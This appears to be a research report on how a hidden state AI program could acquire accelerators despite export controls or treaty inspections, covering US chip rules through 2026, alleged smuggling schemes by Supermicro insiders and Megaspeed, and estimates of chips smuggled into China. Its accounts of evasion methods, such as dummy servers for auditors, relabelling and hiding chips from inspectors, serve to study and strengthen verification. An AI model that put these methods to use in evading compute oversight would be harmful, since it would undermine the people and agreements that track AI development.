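# Acquiring AI chips and hardware support without legitimate imports

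## What a hidden AI program needs and what imports normally provide

A hidden AI program is an attempt by a state or an organisation to develop advanced AI on computing equipment that the authorities responsible for tracking it do not know about. Those authorities might be another country's export-control officials, or inspectors working under an international agreement to limit AI development, though such agreements have only been proposed. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and most of the evidence on how buyers get such chips without permission comes from China. That evidence applies only partly to a program hidden from treaty inspectors, because China is not running one.

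Hardware is the natural point of control because so few companies can make it, and a program that cannot buy from them openly has to get its hardware some other way. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, trace the supply chain to a handful of firms. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

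### Chips, clusters and software

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator splits the work into thousands of small calculations that it does all at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, sells its accelerators as GPUs (graphics processing units), a name that dates from their original use in video games. Its H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, which preceded the faster Blackwell generation. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes a rival line called Ascend.

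An accelerator's circuits are on a piece of silicon called the die. A packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's data and supply it to the circuits. Without HBM, the die would be idle most of the time, waiting for data, so a program that has only bare dies still needs HBM and a way to package them together.

Training a leading model on one accelerator would take centuries, so developers use a cluster of many accelerators, networked closely enough to train one model together. Each accelerator computes its share of a training step, and then they exchange results before the next step can start. The links that carry these results, within and between servers, are called the interconnect. If the interconnect is slow, expensive accelerators sit idle while they wait for results.

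People use the hardware through two layers of software, firmware and a driver. Firmware is stored on the hardware and starts and manages it. The hardware usually accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has digitally signed it. The driver lets the operating system and AI software use the chip.

Compute means computing capacity, or the total calculation done in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This is a coarse number format that suits AI work. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and more memory, so it counts as one H100e. The H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, counts as roughly 0.15.

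### What comes with a legitimate purchase

A company that orders accelerators through ordinary channels usually receives assembled servers rather than loose chips. Each server often holds eight accelerators, and the maker has already run it under load to weed out faulty parts. The company can also order matching network switches, adapters and cables, and have the supplier's engineers install the racks and track down faults, such as a bad cable that slows the whole system. After installation, it gets firmware and driver updates, replacements for parts that fail under warranty, and help from specialists when a training run keeps crashing for no obvious reason.

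A hidden buyer may lose any of these, though not all at once. A smuggled server can arrive in its original box and work perfectly. But if a trader has taken servers apart to disguise them, or has filled an order with second-hand stock, nobody guarantees that the hardware works. Missing switches can delay a cluster just as missing chips can. Without updates, the owner has to keep using old software or get new versions indirectly. Without a warranty, a failed accelerator stays out of use unless the program has spares or someone who can repair it. Engineers who have never built a large cluster will take longer to build one and run it less well.

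In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, which also reports on a large smuggling prosecution, an Nvidia spokesperson says the company "does not provide any service or support" for diverted systems. Nvidia had an obvious interest in making smuggling sound futile. The statement also covers only Nvidia's own help, not what resellers and independent repairers will do for money.

### The routes left to a hidden buyer

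Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale in a country that is allowed to have the chips. The chips then go to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them, which is called diversion. The buyer on paper is often a front company that hides the real purchaser.

The program can rent accelerators in someone else's data center and use them over the internet, so it doesn't have to bring any chips across a border. The owner fully maintains the machines, but also meters their use and can cut the customer off. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts this kind of access for Chinese firms.

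Stockpiling means legally buying hardware before a ban and storing it for later. It works only if the buyer anticipates the ban, and the stored hardware becomes outdated while rivals buy newer chips.

A state that makes its own chips no longer needs to import finished ones, but it still has to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines from abroad until it can make those too.

The last route is to buy chips weak enough to be sold legally and use more of them. This requires extra electricity, cabling and programming effort.

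These routes are substitutes, so closing one pushes demand to the others. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) expect tighter limits on renting to increase the pressure to smuggle. Owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it, so if legal chips become plentiful, demand for rented ones may fall without any new rule.

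### US controls from 2022 to late 2026

The line between legal and illegal chips has moved several times:

- October 2022: The Biden administration began to require licences for advanced chips bound for China. The rule caught accelerators that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed, and Nvidia responded with versions that had a slower interconnect.
- October 2023: The Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and looked at arithmetic speed alone, in total and per area of die. That stopped sales of the slowed versions, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.
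- April 2025: The Trump administration halted exports of the H20. Three months later it reversed itself and told Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

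The last change was large, since Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Commerce Department put it into a rule on January 13, 2026. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, identify downstream users, and prevent unauthorised remote use by third parties. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the 25% tariff applies. Some researchers thought the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese plants to make in 2026.

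The approvals came close to that on paper. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records showing that the department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties by May 11, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba among them. But in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports of H200s so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

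Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China picked up in the autumn, totaling $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports her remarks and a Reuters finding that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

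China caused part of the obstruction. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government, which wants to rely less on American technology, had not let them in. The figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue, which would amount to $4,000 per chip when an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

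As of early December 2026, the sales remain legal under licence, but Nvidia is making none. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said no further limits are necessary, but Congress may add some. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed stricter chip measures for the year-end defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

### Export controls and an international agreement

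Under export controls, the seller's government is the one that wants to stop the chips. The Chinese government may hold up imports to protect Huawei, but it has no duty to find smuggled accelerators and hand them over. A Chinese company can put them in an ordinary data center, hire staff openly and send broken boards out for repair. Under an international agreement, the state itself would have to hide them from foreign inspectors, satellites and any of its own engineers who might talk.

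Because of this difference, a would-be violator would find chips harder to get than the Chinese record suggests. Smugglers today draw on a huge legal trade in chips that nobody tracks after the sale. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would track every new accelerator from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored facility, and would halt production at any plant they could not monitor. Smugglers would then have to take chips that inspectors expected to count. Today, even licensed sales can hide diversion because, as Tang and Tran point out, outsiders have great difficulty verifying who uses a chip once it is inside China.

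There are also reasons to think past smuggling understates what a hidden program could obtain. Most of the smugglers were traders and companies, who stop when the profit no longer justifies the risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, instead assume a well-resourced state that sets out to defeat the inspectors. Such a state could overpay for years and use its intelligence service and its own customs officers. Chinese buyers also had easier options than smuggling for most of this period, so the amount they smuggled is a poor measure of what they could have smuggled without those options.

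A hidden program could also use chips that already exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remainder, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. A government that expected an agreement could set some chips aside before inspectors arrived. One percent of the world total would be about 200,000 chips. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. At that size, 200,000 chips would fill about twenty sites, each near the limit of reliable detection. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

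So the Chinese evidence probably overstates how many new chips a violator could bring in once an agreement was working, and understates how many it could hide at the start.

### The arithmetic of a training run

One formula connects all of these supply problems to the AI model at the end:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, the peak speed doubles, though utilisation usually falls.

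The number of chips shrinks through seizures, faulty deliveries and breakdowns. The annual loss rate is the share of working chips that fail in a year and that the owner cannot repair or replace. At a rate of 10%, a cluster of 10,000 chips would still have about 9,700 after 100 days, so the losses would barely affect a single run of that length. After five years, it would have about 5,900. Losing the manufacturer's support is therefore much worse for a program that has to last than for one that needs a single quick result.

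Peak speed depends first on which chips the program could get. Poor cooling lowers it, because chips automatically slow down when they get too hot. Software that cannot use the chips' faster number formats also lowers it.

A bad network or inexperienced staff mainly reduces utilisation. Mixing chip types reduces it too, since the fast chips wait for the slow ones at every exchange of results. Spreading a run over several small sites helps to hide the run but means the chips must exchange results over long-distance links. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. One remedy they discuss is for inspectors to let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the group's outside connection, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to take part in large-scale training.

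Seconds means time spent training. Late deliveries, crashes and waits for spare parts reduce it, and discovery ends it. A cluster half the size can reach the same total by running for twice as long. An agreement that capped only FLOP per second, the product of the first two factors, would therefore miss a small cluster that ran for years. A cap on total FLOP would require records of use over time. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers use such records to show that they have too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run.

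Because the four factors multiply, a program that falls 20% short on each ends up with 41% of the compute it planned. The formula also applies only if the model fits in the cluster's memory, which is a separate constraint because two collections of chips with the same H100e can hold very different amounts of HBM.

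## Front companies: the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

A front company can deliver thousands of complete AI servers. Two of the largest known cases involve Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. American prosecutors have described the Supermicro case in an indictment, and one of the three defendants has pleaded guilty. The evidence in the Megaspeed case so far comes from press reports, company filings and unfinished investigations.

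### How the Supermicro scheme allegedly worked

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Before the repacking, the shipments looked like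 ordinary trade, and the paperwork did not name the Chinese customers.

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. They also say at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in America went to China from late April to mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion figure covers purchases, so it is an upper limit on the value of the servers delivered by this route.

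The Justice Department does not give the number of chips. At roughly $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 to 80,000 accelerators, and $510 million about 10,000 to 17,000. So a few weeks of shipments could have supplied a cluster as large as the one in the training example above. Some of the chips were probably faster than the H100s in that example, because the indictment also covers Blackwell B200s.

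Supermicro's export compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

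To pass the audits, the men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Supermicro's team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. With eight accelerators each, 2,107 real servers would have held about 17,000 accelerators.

Some of the same dummies were in place when the US Commerce Department inspected in December. A surveillance camera had recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also say Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

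### What Sun admitted and what remains unproved

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027.

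The plea establishes Sun's guilt and leaves little doubt that the smuggling took place. It does not establish the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

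Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August, Supermicro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president when the servers were sold. The company had been in trouble over export controls before (Fortune, 2026).

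### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is harder to judge because a cloud company has a legitimate reason to own many GPUs in Southeast Asia. It can rent them to customers elsewhere without moving them. Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's GPUs ended up in China.

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The legal entity, however, was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name to Megaspeed in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Huang was managing director for eight months.

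Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, yet it spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024. Somebody else probably financed the hardware, perhaps through supplier credit or leases. If so, a front company could handle billions of dollars' worth of accelerators with little money of its own.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia reportedly counted only about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000, or 37% of the imports. These GPUs may not all have been smuggled. Some could have been in storage, in transit or with another owner when Nvidia counted, and the same hardware may appear twice in import records if it crossed a border twice. If only a fifth of the missing GPUs went to China, that would still be 10,000, about as many as in the spring 2025 shipments that prosecutors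 describe in the Supermicro case.

Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the United States has reportedly put the company's Malaysian unit on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating the company for suspected breaches of Singaporean law, and the investigation continues.

The most concrete evidence of restricted chips in China comes from a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes loan documents that Bloomberg reviewed. A firm called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged hardware at the data center as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The hardware included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive,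 Jensen Huang, had claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with GB200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing company owned by a local government agency.

Selling either product to China has always required an American licence. But the documents do not establish that Megaspeed supplied the hardware. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, and that Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". One rack and one server would also account for only a tiny fraction of the GPUs that Nvidia could not find.

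When Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, senators of both parties questioned him about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The relationship matters here if it affected how Nvidia vetted or supplied Megaspeed. American officials are looking into an allegation that Alice Huang spied for Beijing. Singapore's government denies having investigated her.

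Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Jensen Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China. The Republican chair, Tim Scott, called the hearing a search for facts and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every relevant record. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board.

### Smaller cases

Three other cases involve far fewer chips.

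In October 2025, Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over related dealings. Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs in American warehouses with labels from SANDKYAN, a nonexistent company.

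On October 1, 2026, police in California arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. It also quotes an FBI official saying that Lui allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. If prosecutors prove that, the case will resemble a hidden state program more closely than cases in which traders supplied private companies.

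Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell model, entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 servers would contain about 590 accelerators.

| Case | Goods | Rough number of accelerators | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion in servers bought by Company-1 | 50,000–80,000 | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant at large |
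| Megaspeed | At least 136,000 GPUs reportedly imported | 50,000 not found by Nvidia | Under investigation; denies wrongdoing |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million in servers | 6,000–10,000 | Charged |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million in GPUs, including failed exports | 3,000–5,000 | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Keelung | 74 servers said to have entered China | About 590 | Nine people charged |

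The numbers for Supermicro, Lui and Hao Global use the same assumed price of $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, so they could easily be off by a third.

### What smuggled chips cost

The buyer in China pays a mark-up, but its size is hard to establish from these cases because the Justice Department gives the value of the goods, not their final price. If 10,000 accelerators would legally cost $40,000 each, or $400 million in total, a 50% mark-up would add $200 million and a doubling of the price would add $400 million. A company could compare that extra cost with the cost of renting, while a state with no other source of chips might pay it.

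Seizures raise the price further. American authorities seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that caught Hao Global. If all of them came from Hsu's $160 million worth of GPUs, he lost nearly a third, but the true share was probably lower because the operation also covered goods that other people handled. A buyer who loses a third of every order pays 50% more for each chip that arrives, before anyone takes a profit.

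The buyer may also have to pay in advance. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China to help fund the scheme. An advance payment is hard to recover if customs officers stop the shipment, because the buyer can hardly sue.

Every layer of brokers takes a share and adds someone who could expose the scheme. Gong's alleged network included straw buyers, who bought the GPUs under false pretences for someone else, as well as warehouse workers, a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. The Supermicro case involved brokers on the Chinese side, executives at Company-1 and the firm that repacked the boxes. A front company can be cheap. In a separate case in Tampa, the supposed buyer of the GPUs was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors.

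These steps take time. Supermicro's holds delayed shipments even though insiders worked to lift them, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story to tell the authorities to get detained equipment released. But $510 million worth of servers moved within a few weeks in 2025, so delays were not a major obstacle once the route was running.

Small or mixed deliveries are a bigger problem for brokers who collect chips from many sellers. The Keelung servers were all of one type, but 590 accelerators are too few for a large training run. Hao Global dealt in both H100s and H200s, which can work together without much waiting, though a program that splits a model evenly between them leaves the H200s' extra memory unused. Adding the faster B200s would waste more. Company-1 avoided most of this by ordering directly from a manufacturer, which could supply many matching servers.

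Sellers may also cheat their buyers. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for the Hong Kong logistics company, presumably because someone along the chain wanted to know what was in the boxes. Anyone who can have thousands of dummy servers made for auditors could also sell some to a customer, although prosecutors have not alleged that anyone did.

### How the cases came to light

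Large schemes leave records, and investigators who find one shipment can use them to trace earlier ones. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss order sizes, delivery addresses in China and ways to deceive auditors. Investigators may still be able to read such messages if they obtain a phone or a participant cooperates. Sun's agreement to provide information could therefore expose undiscovered shipments.

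Payments also leave records, as the transfers to Hao Global did. The Shanghai hardware became publicly known because its owners, seeking loans, registered it as collateral. The filing included the rack's serial number, which let Bloomberg trace it to the manufacturer.

The owners can risk that kind of exposure only because they have little to fear at home, where they can use a smuggled rack as collateral for a bank loan. A program hiding from treaty inspectors would leave fewer traces, but it could not borrow from ordinary lenders, so a government would probably have to fund it.

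These schemes are often exposed too late to prevent a training run. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. Servers allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 had been gone for about three months when Supermicro's auditors visited, and about seven months when the Commerce Department did. Once installed, a cluster needs only about 100 days to complete a run of the size calculated above. The American authorities punished a participant and may have closed the route, but there is no sign that they recovered the servers.

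These cases also include only schemes that were discovered. Smugglers who moved fewer chips or were more careful with their messages may still be operating. Estimates of total smuggling are much less certain than the figures for any one case because they have to allow for undetected schemes.

### Whether the sellers and officials were inattentive

The two biggest cases both involved privileged access to a seller. Company-1 allegedly had help from a Supermicro board member, and Nvidia had approved Megaspeed as a partner. The smaller cases relied mainly on false paperwork, relabelling and third countries, and none was worth much more than a few hundred million dollars. Five cases are too few to prove that access explains the difference in size, but it is plausible, because a stranger who orders thousands of servers attracts questions that a trusted customer can avoid.

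Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, stopped shipments and went to check in person. If the charges are true, they failed because senior colleagues worked against them and because they accepted machines that did not work. Better-trained staff might have asked to see a server running, but they would still have had trouble overruling a co-founder who wanted the sale.

Nvidia's case is weaker. Four days is very little time to examine a company with no record in the business, and Megaspeed later became a huge customer. According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Nvidia eventually counted Megaspeed's GPUs and reportedly cut the company off, but by then it had sold Megaspeed far more hardware than it could find. Like every seller, Nvidia also had a financial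 reason not to look too hard.

Government policies also made smuggling easier. In a Los Angeles case, exporters declared Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries did not require an American licence at the time, so the papers seemed valid when the goods left. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it does prosecute fraud under its own laws. The United States' new licence requirement for five countries, including these two, limits such exports, but it would not have stopped a front company from lying about what happened after delivery.

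Volumes of this size required a system in which a seller's main duty ended at delivery and later checks were rare and easy to fool, but they did not require everyone to be careless.

### What would survive strict tracking

Dummy servers would be the first trick to fail under serious inspections. Inspectors could pick machines at random and have them run a calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time. If 10% of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of 30 would include at least one 96% of the time. At Company-1's warehouses, where nearly everything on show was allegedly fake, testing one or two would probably have been enough. Location checks built into the chips might achieve something similar without a visit.

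Smugglers would then need to remove chips before inspectors first counted them, or have them written off as broken or scrapped. Both would require help from inside a factory or data center. The Supermicro case suggests that insiders will help for a share of the profits, and a state could also use threats or appeals to patriotism. Inspectors could rotate their teams and choose their own samples so that nobody at the site could arrange for a friendly auditor.

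Small diversions would be harder to rule out than large ones, but they add up slowly. A program would need about 17 deliveries of the size alleged in Keelung to collect 10,000 accelerators. If each delivery had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 83% chance of discovering at least one. Using a separate network for each delivery would limit how much one arrest could reveal, but the program would have to find 17 sets of brokers it could trust.

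A government hiding chips on its own territory would have a large advantage over these smugglers because it would not need to get anything across a border. It could take accelerators out of a registered data center, replace them with replicas and use its own police to keep people quiet. Shipping records and foreign customs officers would not help detect this, so inspectors would need to be able to enter the building and test the machines themselves.

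## How many chips have been smuggled: the estimates for China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, finds that smugglers had probably brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, or about 466,000 chips. That would be around a third of the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

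Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch estimated the total at two stages of the trade. It added up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains outside China, and it multiplied the number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each one sold. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### How the simulation works

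Both calculations use a Monte Carlo simulation, a way to calculate with uncertain numbers. For each unknown, such as the number of vendors, the analyst chooses a range and decides which values in it are more likely. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

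The interval is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. The analysts had to set the most important ranges by judgment, based on a few dozen news reports and court cases.

### Chips that left for China

Epoch's list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. The next largest case is Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, with 10,000. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s, an older Nvidia chip that counts as about a third of an H100. Epoch leaves out attempts known to have failed. For Hao Global, it counts only the 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, far fewer than $160 million would buy.

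Some of these allegations may be wrong, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI therefore assumes that China received between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion worth of servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. At the midpoint of each range, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and everyone else 30,000. Epoch AI then subtracts about another 20% from the total for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 153,000 H100e.

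The last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed, by dividing by the share of smuggled compute that has come to light. Epoch's median for this detection rate is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80%. (A footnote gives the top of the range as 60%.) The choice matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total implied by 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|
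| 80% | About 190,000 |
| 60% | About 255,000 |
| 25% | About 610,000 |
| 10% | About 1.5 million |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. So uncertainty about detection alone produces nearly the full width of that interval.

The evidence for the 25% detection rate is thin because it comes from other kinds of crime. Epoch drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It reasonably chose a higher rate than is usual for some other illicit trades, because catching a regular smuggler also exposes earlier deliveries.

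Applying one detection rate to every kind of scheme is also questionable. At 25%, about 460,000 H100e would have gone unnoticed, equal to more than five more schemes the size of the Supermicro one after the same discounts. Large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. If so, either the undetected chips came through a great many small dealers, or there are fewer undetected chips than the median implies. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its own diversion model supports less certainty than that.

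### Chips on sale in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

Epoch AI used such reports to estimate that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers import chips themselves, so Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. The simulation gives a higher total because a few very large vendors raise the average.

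Epoch had less evidence for 2025 and widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July, when the United States had halted exports of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one reseller, Gate of the Era.

Epoch's model also assumes that vendors' sales are partly linked, with a common shock affecting all of them and each vendor varying individually as well. If sales varied independently, some vendors' high sales would offset others' low sales, and the total would look too certain. Assuming that all vendors sold the same amount would make the range far too wide, because one high draw would be multiplied across the whole market.

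The resale side gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combined the two sides by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion side. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure. Both distributions have a long upper tail, so an unusually high draw raises an average more than an unusually low draw lowers it.

Averaging also narrowed the interval. That would be fully justified if the two sides' errors were independent, but the two sides share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some chips on sale in mid-2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The interval should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

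### Why other estimates are lower

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used their 2024 figure in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and added its own simulation for 2025.

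| Estimate (medians) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips, about 103,000 H100e | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

(Epoch's yearly medians do not add up exactly to its total, because medians of skewed distributions generally don't.)

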